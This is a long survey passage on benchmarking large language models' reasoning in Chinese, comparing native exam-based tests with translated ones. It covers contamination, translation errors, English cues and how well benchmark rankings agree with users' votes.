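Some exam-based tests require the model to write text, presumably in Chinese. Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models*, scored written answers in six areas, including the medical, judicial and accounting exams. *ExplainCPE* (2023) uses the pharmacist exam and requires the model to explain its answer.

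### When the model has already seen the exam

The Gaokao is the most obvious source of hard Chinese questions, and GAOKAO-Bench, another test from 2023, uses its questions. But Gaokao papers and their answers are widely available on the Chinese internet, as are those of the national professional exams, so training data collected from the web may include them, which researchers call contamination.

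If a model has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the questions and can solve a share $s$ of the others, its score is

$$m + (1-m)s$$

A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 60% of the rest scores 68%. Contamination can also distort a comparison of languages. If the model has memorised the questions in Chinese but doesn't recognise them in English, it would score 68% in Chinese and 60% in English, although it reasons equally well in both. This could be why QwQ-32B-Preview did slightly better in Chinese than in English on the 118 Gaokao questions in the experiment on blocking English. Those were fill-in-the-blank questions with short answers, which a model can memorise as easily as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

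Huang and colleagues tried to keep their test questions out of training data by using mock exams and local school exams instead of official papers. They took most questions from PDF and Word files, which are less likely to end up in training data than ordinary web pages. They also kept the answers to the main test set private, so developers have to submit their model's answers to get a score. This keeps the official answer key out of training data, but the data may still include a mock exam that was free to download in 2023, with its original answers.

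Li and colleagues also took most of their questions from PDFs, but they then published all of CMMLU, including the answers. Any model trained since could have learned from it, so a high score today is weaker evidence of ability than it would have been in 2023. A new Gaokao takes place every June, so an experimenter could compare a model's scores on exams from before and after its training data ended. A sharp drop on the newer exams would suggest memorisation, if the exams are equally hard.

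### Knowledge and reasoning in a single score

A wrong answer to the acid question could come from not knowing what pH means or from an algebra mistake, and the score doesn't show which. Other questions need hardly any reasoning. One C-Eval question is about the Lorenz curve, a graph of how a country's income is divided. Its four options combine a larger or smaller Gini coefficient with more or less equal income. A model that knows only that a larger coefficient means more inequality can rule out two options and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

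Guessing raises all the scores. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so GPT-4's 66.4% on C-Eval corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers. The true figure would be lower if the model could often rule out one or two options.

Overall CMMLU scores can hide large differences between subjects. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model, scored 9 points below GPT-4 overall, but it was 17 points behind in science, technology and mathematics and less than 3 behind in subjects specific to China. Li and colleagues also found that asking models to work step by step didn't help most of them. Either many of the questions depend on recall, or the models of 2023 were poor at using their own working.

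Chinese models also consistently outscored foreign models on China's professional qualification exams in *QualBench* (2025). Qwen2.5 beat GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is generally the more advanced model. The paper attributes this to local knowledge, which makes sense for exams that depend on Chinese regulations. The results are much weaker evidence of better reasoning in Chinese than of better local knowledge.

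### CHARM: testing the facts separately

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHARM, a test designed to separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning. It has 1,800 multiple-choice questions, half about common sense that people share worldwide and half about Chinese topics such as history, customs, entertainment and geography. Both halves use the same seven types of task. Many of the questions in the global half are translated from English.

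One task is to spot anachronisms. An invented example is 李白看了看手表，然后写了一首诗 ("Li Bai looked at his watch and then wrote a poem"). Li Bai lived in the eighth century, long before watches existed. A model could miss the anachronism because it lacks the information about when Li Bai lived or because it fails to use it. For four of the seven tasks, Sun and colleagues therefore wrote separate questions about each fact the model would need, such as which dynasty Li Bai lived in. The model answers these 759 questions in its own words, and the answers are graded on whether they get the fact right.

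They then looked only at reasoning questions for which a model had answered every linked question correctly:

| Model (2023) | Reasoning questions with all facts known, out of 500 | Correct answers to those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 106 | 49% |
| Qwen-7B | 323 | 64% |
| Qwen-72B | 402 | 84% |

Vicuna, an English-oriented model, lacked at least one fact for most of the questions. Even when it had all the facts, it may have done no better than guessing, because 350 of the 500 questions have only two options. Qwen-7B knew far more of the facts but often failed to apply them. The three models answered different sets of questions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Sun and colleagues couldn't use one common set, because there were only 28 questions for which all 19 of their models knew every fact.

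GPT-4 scored 84.3% on the global common-sense questions and 77.3% on the Chinese ones, but most of that gap comes from a single task about dates and times, where it fell from 98% to 60%. Qwen-72B fell from 92% to 59% on the same task, so the Chinese questions there are probably just harder. Comparing the two models on the same questions avoids this problem. GPT-4 was 2.8 points ahead of Qwen-72B on global common sense and 4.1 points behind on Chinese common sense. The prompts may have contributed to this reversal, since GPT-4 was instructed to restate the question in English and Qwen-72B to reason in Chinese.

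Sun and colleagues also varied the reasoning language, which makes CHARM one of the few native tests with direct evidence on how that language affects accuracy. The table shows the models' average accuracy when they were told to reason in Chinese, when they were told to reason in English, and when a translation program first put the question into English.

| Models | Common sense | Reason in Chinese | Reason in English | Translate, then reason in English |
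|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Chinese-oriented | Chinese | 62.2% | 56.4% | 47.8% |
| 12 Chinese-oriented | Global | 62.6% | 60.0% | 63.2% |
| 7 English-oriented | Chinese | 46.3% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| 7 English-oriented | Global | 47.4% | 51.4% | 55.9% |

For the Chinese-oriented models, reasoning in English lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on Chinese topics and 2.6 points on global ones. Translating the question first lowered their accuracy by 14.4 points on Chinese topics but did not lower it on global ones. Names of people, songs and dishes probably lose information in translation, and a model that learned about them in Chinese may not recognise them in English. Reasoning in English improved the English-oriented models' accuracy only on global topics.

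Advice to reason in English, which is based mostly on translated mathematics problems, may therefore be wrong for questions about China. However, the models tested were chat models from 2023 and early 2024, which were much weaker than the reasoning models in the later experiments.

### CC-MOR: chaining facts together

You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective*, built longer questions out of simple facts. Their test, CC-MOR, appeared in October 2025. They started from existing questions, including CHARM's questions about single facts. A language model wrote a new question about each answer, then another about the answer to that, and so on. One chain runs like this:

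1. Who wrote 少湖文集 (a collection of writings)? Xu Jie.
2. Which dynasty did Xu Jie live in? The Ming.
3. In which year did the Ming dynasty finally fall? 1644.

A language model then merged the chain into one question that doesn't reveal the intermediate steps: in which year did the dynasty of the author of 少湖文集 finally fall? Other models filtered out vague questions and those whose answers change over time, and two people checked each finished question. The final test has 480 questions with three steps and 166 with six.

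The test relies less on facts about China than its name suggests. For example, one six-step question starts with a Swedish king and ends with the telephone area code of Richmond, Virginia. A model could have learned every fact in that question from English sources.

You et al. tested each model in two ways. In the stepwise version, the model answered each step separately, with the correct answer to the previous step provided. In the other version, it received only the merged question. The models replied in free text, and the published sample replies are in Chinese. Three language models judged whether each reply matched the reference answer in meaning, so a correct answer in English could presumably pass too.

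| Model | Three steps: each step | Three steps: whole question | Six steps: each step | Six steps: whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 85.1% | 73.4% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 85.9% | 75.9% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | 80.0% | 71.0% | 83.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.4% | 56.1% | 70.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025), thinking on | 66.0% | 49.3% | 68.6% | 41.9% |
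| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025), thinking off | 57.2% | 21.1% | 60.9% | 17.9% |

The first three models are too close to rank on six-step questions, where the standard error of each score is about 4 points.

Models should score lower on whole questions than on single steps even if they combine facts well, because one wrong step is enough to spoil an answer. You et al. take the lower scores as a sign that models struggle to combine facts. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it will answer a question with $k$ steps correctly with probability $q^k$. For DeepSeek-R1 and six steps, this gives 0.869⁶, or 43%, but the model scored 66.9%.

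The steps probably aren't independent, since a chain about a well-known subject is likely to be easy throughout. Models may also use shortcuts. A model that has never heard of 少湖文集 can guess the Ming dynasty, because China had only a few long-lasting dynasties. Either way, the drop in accuracy from single steps to whole questions doesn't by itself show that models have trouble combining facts.

The two Qwen3 rows are better evidence. Turning on thinking raised the model's accuracy by 9 points on single steps and by 28 points on whole three-step questions. If thinking had only helped the model recall facts, the gain on three-step questions would have been about 10 points, according to the formula above. Written reasoning therefore seems to help the model link the facts.

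The language of the prompt made little difference to accuracy. On 300 of the questions, two Chinese models averaged 63.9% with Chinese prompts and 62.6% with English ones across four prompt styles. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 59.6% with Chinese prompts and 59.5% with English ones. In a separate trial with 100 questions, letting models search the web raised accuracy by about 9.5 points on average, so missing knowledge was a larger obstacle than the prompt language.

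### The University of Hong Kong's evaluation

Most of the tests above check only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 38 postgraduate researchers score replies for accuracy, logical coherence and conciseness. 90% of the questions were new or heavily adapted, which reduces the risk of contamination. The rest came from the 2024 and 2025 Gaokao papers and from existing tests.

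Half of the overall score is for basic logic. In one logic question, a seminar includes at least five young teachers who are female, at least six female teachers who are middle-aged or older, and at least seven young women who are teachers. The first and last groups are the same people, so at least 7 + 6 = 13 of the teachers are women. The other half of the score covers common sense, school and university subjects, decisions under uncertainty, and ethics. In one ethics question, a manager pressures a new employee to hide financial problems.

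The table shows the first five of the 36 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 (Thinking) tied with DeepSeek-R1 for fifth place.

| Model | Basic logic | Common sense | Subjects | Uncertainty | Ethics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 95 | 97 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 93 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 94 | 88 | 98 | 88 | 83 | 91.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 73 | 80 | 91 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 96 | 97 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 90.5 |
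| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 78 | 82 | 89.5 |

The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to logic. If all five columns counted equally, o3 would drop from third place to eleventh and Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise to second. The ranking also differs from CC-MOR's, where the thinking version of Doubao 1.5 averaged 66% on whole questions, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o1. Without margins of error, a lead of one or two points means little.

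Most of the sample questions need a written reply, but none of the three criteria concerns the language of that reply. The language can affect how hard a question is. One common-sense question asks what you call your mother's sister's husband's son's elder brother's mother. "Aunt" is enough in English, but a Chinese answer has to be more exact because Chinese has different words for a mother's sister (姨妈) and a father's sister (姑姑).

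### Chinese in five regions

All these tests treat Chinese as one language with one set of users. By contrast, *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,607 questions about local expressions in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In one, someone recalls always ordering a cup of 踢球 at the coffee shop as a child. The words mean "kick a ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore they can also mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. The model has to identify the reply based on a misunderstanding, which is about how naughty it was to play football in a coffee shop.

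A question can have several correct options, and a model must select all of them and no others. With four options, random guessing succeeds about once in 15 tries. The model answers only with the letters of the options it selects.

| | Mainland China | Taiwan | Hong Kong | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 78.8% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 81.0% | 77.6% | 61.5% | 71.9% | 57.7% |
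| Qwen3-30B (2025) | 69.2% | 75.6% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 36.5% |
| SEA-LION-v4-27B | 67.7% | 74.2% | 8.5% | 61.5% | 36.9% |
| Average of 11 models | 58.1% | 60.9% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 31.5% |
| People | 85.6% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% | 79.5% |

On average, the models scored 29.4 points higher on the Taiwanese questions than on the Singaporean ones, while people scored only 3.9 points higher. Part of the models' gap comes from the format, because the number of correct options varies by region. When Zheng and colleagues weighted the questions so that each region had the same mix, the gap shrank to 19 points.

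The wording of the questions may matter too. In the published examples, the Taiwanese questions ask which replies show understanding, while the Singaporean one asks which show misunderstanding. Models from 2023 did worse on CMMLU questions containing a negative, and asking for misunderstandings may cause similar trouble. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Malaysian example also asks for misunderstandings and the models did much better on Malaysian questions.

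No model scored highest for every region. DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly matched human performance on the Hong Kong questions, many of which are in written Cantonese, but scored 15 points below GPT-5.1 on the Singapore questions. SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, did no better on the Singapore questions than Qwen3-30B.

As in CHARM, the model got some questions wrong even though it knew the words. Zheng and colleagues had GLM-4-32B explain the local terms in each question. It explained every term correctly in 51% of the mainland questions it got wrong and 40% of the Singaporean ones. Telling five models to act as an expert on the region raised accuracy in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, and by an average of 3.8 points for Singapore. The models evidently had some local knowledge that they didn't use unless prompted to.

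In other cases the models lack the knowledge. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) asked models questions about facts that appear in a local edition of Wikipedia, such as the Cantonese one, but not in the larger Mandarin edition. The models failed to answer the questions, but did much better when the prompt included the opening section of the local article.

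## When a translated test misleads

A Chinese test translated from English has a matching English version, which one written in Chinese usually lacks. *XNLI* (2018), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, gives the main argument for translation, which is that it keeps the material as similar as possible across languages. If a model solves the pen problem in English but fails it in Chinese, the arithmetic can't be the reason, because it is the same in both.

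This argument assumes that translation changes only the language. In practice, a translated test can misrepresent a model's ability in three ways:

- A wrong translation changes the question, so a model that reasons correctly loses marks.
- Wording that stays close to the English may help a model that learned mostly from English text, which would raise its score.
- Content chosen for English speakers may test the wrong knowledge. A problem about quarters and dimes partly tests whether the solver knows American coins, however good the translation is.

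### Errors that change the answer

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on school math problems machine-translated into eleven languages. In one English problem, eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, so the answer is 40. In the Chinese version, every apartment is vacant, which changes the answer to 500.

Another problem asks what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", or 702 altogether. Another 99 spotted puppies bring the total to 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Chinese translation leaves out "with spots", so only the 99 count and the answer becomes 11%. All twelve models scored zero on the two Chinese versions of this problem, although together they solved 30.6% of the other Chinese problems.

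Someone who doesn't know about the mistranslation will probably blame the model. Beesetty had Claude Sonnet 5 look for answers in which a model noticed an important detail and then dropped it. Claude reported this in 27 of 32 Chinese and Bengali answers to the puppy problem, whose Bengali translation has the same omission. Native speakers checked the answers in two separate rounds and found it in only 4 answers in one round and 8 in the other. One of them pointed out that the Chinese question never mentioned the spots.

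A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the original. This catches the error in the apartment problem, where the Chinese version is missing the number eight, but not the one in the puppy problem, where every number is still there.

Human translation doesn't rule out errors either. Professionals translated the school mathematics test MGSM, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found mistakes in the translations. One English question asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. The researchers looked for translated questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked that models could now solve them. They also reworded 22 of the 250 English questions, mostly to remove ambiguities.

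| Model | English, original | Chinese, original | English, corrected | Chinese, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 97.6% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 98.8% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 96.4% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 94.4% | 85.6% | 97.2% | 89.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 97.3% | 91.6% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

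The average gap between English and Chinese scores shrank from nearly 6 points to less than 1.5, and most of the remaining gap came from two small Gemma models. Peter and colleagues also fixed the program that extracts the final number from a reply. This raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points but didn't change any model's Chinese score, so the improvement in Chinese came entirely from the corrected questions.

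Revising questions until models could solve them made some improvement almost inevitable, and it may also have made correctly translated but hard questions easier. The corrected scores are also too close to 100% to show whether there is a gap on harder problems. Still, anyone who used the uncorrected version to compare GPT-5 in the two languages would have found a 3.6-point weakness in Chinese that may not exist.

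PolyMath took its easiest problems from MGSM and may have inherited some of these errors, but those problems make up only a fifteenth of its score. For the three harder levels, Wang and colleagues recorded how often people found faults in GPT-4o's draft translations. Mathematicians listed the terms each translation had to get right, and language experts then checked the translations at a rate of about eight problems an hour.

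| PolyMath level | Chinese drafts with a content error | Chinese drafts that were hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.8% (6 of 125) | 7.2% (9) |
| High | 4.8% (6) | 8.8% (11) |
| Top | 6.4% (8) | 13.6% (17) |

The experts corrected these drafts before Wang and colleagues released the test. If the errors had remained and every content error had made its problem impossible to solve, the hypothetical model that scored 47.3 in the earlier PolyMath example would have lost about 2.3 points. The measured gaps between English and Chinese on PolyMath were 3.1 to 5.2 points, so uncorrected translations alone could have produced a gap about three-quarters the size of the smallest one.

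Chinese is also one of the easier languages to translate tests into. In Swahili, 15% to 20% of GPT-4o's draft translations had content errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that reviewers found only 20% of the questions in a machine-translated Icelandic science test acceptable, though they counted language mistakes as well as factual ones.

Translation errors distort comparisons between English and Chinese questions, but they matter much less when the questions stay the same and only the reasoning language changes. A model that reads about puppies without spots will answer 11% whether it reasons in Chinese or English. The comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Chinese and English reasoning on PolyMath's Chinese questions is therefore fairly safe from this problem.

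### How much accuracy errors cost

In May 2026, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated the average effect of an error. They used machine translations of three English tests into 20 European languages, so their figures may not apply to Chinese. Comparing accuracy on good and bad translations isn't enough, because a difficult question may also be difficult to translate. They therefore took account of whether the same model had solved the English original:

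$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\, y_{EN} + C)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the translation contains an error, $S$ is 1 if the English original has a problem, and $y_{EN}$ is 1 if the model solved the English version. Each is 0 otherwise. $C$ adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which of four language models marked them. For questions that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. When GPT-5.2 (2025) marked the errors, the drop was 6.76 points and 63% of the translated answers were to questions with at least one error, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76).

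The 63% is far above PolyMath's figure of about 5% because it includes minor errors and awkward style. The markings are also unreliable. GPT-5.2's agreement with professional translators scored 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Random marking mistakes would tend to make the estimated loss too small. But a single right or wrong answer in English is a crude measure of a question's difficulty, so some of the apparent loss may still come from harder questions.

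Thellmann and colleagues also predicted how the models would have scored without translation errors and found that the models' ranking hardly changed. Their formula nearly guarantees this result because it gives an error the same effect on every model before the conversion to a probability. It therefore can't show whether a model is unusually sensitive to poor translations.

Newly translated tests may contain fewer translation errors. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), current frontier models translate better than the older tools that were used to translate some popular tests. But the errors in those tests will remain until someone corrects them.

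### English cues and errors in one score

Besides introducing errors, a translation may leave traces of English. Valentini and colleagues distinguish the traces that any translation leaves from interference, the traces of a particular source language. Interference could raise a model's score. For example, a model that saw a well-known English exam question in training may recognise it more easily if the Chinese keeps the English word order.

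Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed that small side effects of translation can matter. The models they studied had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and were very sensitive to how many words the two sentences shared. If a translator translates the sentences separately, "pen" might become 笔 in one and 钢笔 in the other, so the Chinese pair shares fewer words than the English pair. The researchers used these findings to improve the best results on XNLI by 4.3 points with one method and 2.8 with another.

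A May 2026 audit by Zezheng Lin, Fengming Liu and Handi Li, *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to separate English cues from errors in the Chinese version of MMMLU. MMMLU is OpenAI's translation of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Their starting point is this formula:

$$\text{observed score} - \text{natural-Chinese score} = \text{cue effect} + \text{error effect}$$

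The natural-Chinese score is what the model would get if the same questions were in fully natural Chinese. Suppose it is 70%, cues from English add 3 points, and translation errors subtract 4. The observed score is then 69%, only one point lower, because the two larger effects mostly cancel out.

No one can observe the natural-Chinese score directly, so Lin and colleagues used four indirect estimates:

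| Estimate | What it compares | What it fails to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | The English originals with the Chinese questions translated back into English | Errors in either translation, and awkward English |
| Annotation | Ratings of how visible the English is in each question with the back-translation results | The quality of the ratings, and the same translation errors |
| Native control | Chinese MMMLU with the native test INCLUDE | Differences in topic, difficulty and familiarity |
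| Rewriting | The translated questions with the same questions rewritten in more natural Chinese | Corrections, mistakes or hints that the rewriting adds |

For the back-translation estimate, Lin and colleagues drew 228 of MMMLU's 14,042 questions and 100 questions from Belebele, a reading test also available in many languages. DeepSeek's chat model translated the Chinese versions back into English, and three OpenAI models answered both the original English questions and the back-translated ones. If the models rely on English patterns that are lost in translation to Chinese and back, they should do worse on the back-translated questions. Lin and colleagues dropped questions whose wording had changed too much. Two of the dropped questions were completely different in English and Chinese because OpenAI's files were misaligned.

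On MMMLU, GPT-4o (2024) scored 81.8% with the original English questions and 78.9% with the back-translated ones. It solved ten questions only in the original and four only in the back-translation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across both tests and all three models, the gap is 2.2 points. The three models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. Lin and colleagues therefore used a clustered bootstrap, which draws questions at random thousands of times and keeps all the models' answers to a question together. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.4 points, which only just excludes zero. Without GPT-5.4-mini (2026), which often returned an empty reply, the gap is 1.5 points and the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.9.

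Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret. If the Chinese translation leaves out "with spots", the back-translation will too, and the model will fail the back-translated question. The omission lowers the Chinese score, but because it also widens the gap, it would look like evidence that English cues raise that score. The models also never read Chinese in this comparison.

The annotation estimate adds almost nothing. Lin and colleagues planned to have at least two bilingual people rate the questions, but instead they asked one language model to rate 30. It completed 26, and 25 of those had no back-translation gap to explain. The researchers treat the exercise as a trial of the rating scale.

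### Rewriting the same questions

The rewriting estimate comes closest to the formula because rewriting changes the wording and is meant to leave everything else the same. DeepSeek's chat model rewrote 119 of the MMMLU questions in more natural Chinese, and Lin and colleagues compared five models' answers before and after. They left out a sixth model, GLM-4.5 (2025), because it gave a readable answer to only 34% of the rewritten questions.

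Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on average, with an interval from −1.7 to +7.1. It rose by 10.3 points on questions labelled as rich in leftover English and fell by 1.5 points on those labelled as having little of it. At first sight, this suggests that natural wording helps most on questions with the most leftover English.

However, the labels are based on the models' earlier answers, not the wording. A question counted as having a lot of leftover English if all three OpenAI models had solved it in English and at least one had failed it in Chinese. It counted as having little if all three had solved it in both languages. The OpenAI models therefore started with perfect Chinese scores on these easier questions and could only get worse, whereas at least one had room to improve on each of the others. Any rewording that changed a few answers at random would tend to produce the same pattern. Lin and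 colleagues could check this by rewriting the questions in different but equally English-sounding Chinese.

If traces of English were helping the models, removing them should have lowered the scores. Instead, the scores rose slightly, if they changed at all, perhaps because the rewriting cleared up confusing translations. The experiment therefore gives no sign that English cues inflate Chinese MMMLU scores, although it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

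Some of the rewritten questions weren't equivalent to the originals. One of the researchers checked 50 and rejected one that had lost a list of statements needed to answer it. An independent checker accepted only 46 and raised concerns such as a half-sister being confused with a stepsister and an added explanation that might hint at the answer. On the questions that both accepted, the average gain was 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +6.8.

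An earlier run of this experiment seemed to show that rewriting affected Chinese and American models differently. A formatting mistake had printed the answer letters twice in the rewritten questions, as in "A. A.", and the difference disappeared after Lin and colleagues fixed it.

### A ranking that reverses

The native-control estimate gives the most striking result. Six models answered the 228 translated MMMLU questions and the 545 questions from INCLUDE:

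| Model | Translated (MMMLU) | Native (INCLUDE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.782 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.674 | 0.645 | +0.029 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.803 | 0.791 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 0.767 | 0.845 | −0.078 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.727 | 0.851 | −0.125 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.612 | 0.572 | +0.040 |

GPT-4o leads Qwen-Max by 5.7 points on the translated questions and trails it by 6.9 points on the native ones. A company choosing a model for Chinese users could pick either, depending on which test it used.

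If we treat the scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points on the translated questions and 2.3 on the native ones. GPT-4o's lead could therefore be chance, but Qwen-Max's probably isn't. The total swing of 12.6 points is also larger than chance would usually produce.

The difference between Qwen-Max's scores doesn't establish that awkward translation holds it back, because the two tests contain different questions. MMMLU includes subjects such as American history, while INCLUDE draws on Chinese regional exams. Qwen-Max's training data may have covered more of the material in those exams, or even included some of the questions. The native questions might also be easier for it for reasons unrelated to language or culture, such as the mix of subjects.

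If unnatural Chinese were the main reason for the reversal, natural wording in the rewriting experiment should have helped Qwen-Max and DeepSeek's model more than it helped the OpenAI models. The two groups gained almost the same amount, 2.5 and 2.4 points. That comparison is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points either way, so wording could explain part of the swing, but content or familiarity probably explains more. Localised prompts in Marco-Bench-MIF raised average accuracy in Chinese by less than two points, which also suggests that better wording has a limited effect.

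A better test would start with questions from both countries and write two versions of each, one in natural Chinese and one in Chinese that sounds translated. Researchers could then see whether the reversal depends on the content or the wording.

### Knowledge chosen for English speakers

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would be a test designed for English speakers. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, often about Western countries. Models ranked differently on these questions than on the culturally neutral ones. *MultiLoKo* (2025) compared questions about local topics in 31 languages with questions translated from English. For some languages, a model's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points.

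Despite gaps like these, a translated test can still be useful for choosing a model, as long as the best models on it are also the best on native questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by comparing 29 models on translated versions of MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. For tests without ties, tau is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means about 22 pairs are reversed, and a tau of 0.51 means about 99 are.

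Strong models tend to do well on every test, so high agreement may only reflect general ability. Thellmann and colleagues therefore also predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language, then added its translated MMLU score as a predictor. The fourth column shows how much more of the variation in native scores this explained.

| Native test | Language | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained | Evidence that the translated score helps |
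|---|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

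A translated MMLU score best predicted results on exams that cover similar subjects. It was worst at predicting results on the test of facts about Sweden, but that test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so the format may be part of the reason. Local content doesn't always make the score a poor predictor, as the Norwegian quiz shows.

The high agreement on some tests may mislead anyone comparing leading models. The 29 models ranged from fewer than 2 billion parameters to at least 70 billion, and a large model will usually beat a tiny one on any test. A test is much more likely to rank two strong models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, in the wrong order. Only three of the top five models on the Danish citizenship tests were also in the top five on translated MMLU, and the same was true for the test of facts about Sweden.

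None of these languages is Chinese, and one program, DeepL, produced all the translations. The problem may be worse with Chinese models, since developers in China probably train them on much more local material than the models in this study received in Estonian or Danish.

### Agreement with users' votes

A test can also be judged by whether its best models are the ones that people prefer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, surveyed 2,024 papers with tests in languages other than English. They also ran 30 models on several tests and compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. The survey's best-known result is that native tests agree better with local judgement than translated ones, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.47. Both figures are for Chinese, and each comes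 from one test:

| Test | Chinese questions | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Translated | 0.55 |
| *Global MMLU* (general knowledge) | Translated | 0.49 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Translated | 0.47 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Translated | 0.23 |
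| XQuAD (reading) | Translated | 0.11 |

Two translated tests matched users' judgments better than CMMLU did, so the type of task seems to matter more than whether a test was originally written in Chinese. Wu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and science problems may also translate better than others.

Comparing CMMLU with MMLU is fairer because both are broad exam-based tests, but 30 models are too few to be sure of the difference. A standard approximation gives overlapping 95% confidence intervals of about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for MMLU. The tests also contain different questions, as with the two rankings of GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, so CMMLU's better agreement could come from the subjects, the difficulty or the wording.

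Human translation hardly improved agreement. The correlation was 0.49 for the human-translated *Global MMLU* and 0.47 for the Google Translate version. If translation errors were the main problem, correcting them should have helped more.

Users' votes are also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues found that about 30% to 45% of users' requests involved writing, which none of these tests measures. People may vote for a reply because it reads well, even if its reasoning is weaker. People who vote on a research site may also differ from ordinary users.

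### Translating the question into English first

A model can work on an English translation of a Chinese question and have its answer translated back, instead of reasoning in Chinese. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two Chinese models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows their accuracy on MGSM's Chinese questions.

| Method | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
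| Chinese question, reasoning in Chinese | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Chinese question, reasoning in English | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Google Translate first | 81.6% | 71.2% |
| NLLB (an open translation model) first | 58.8% | 56.0% |

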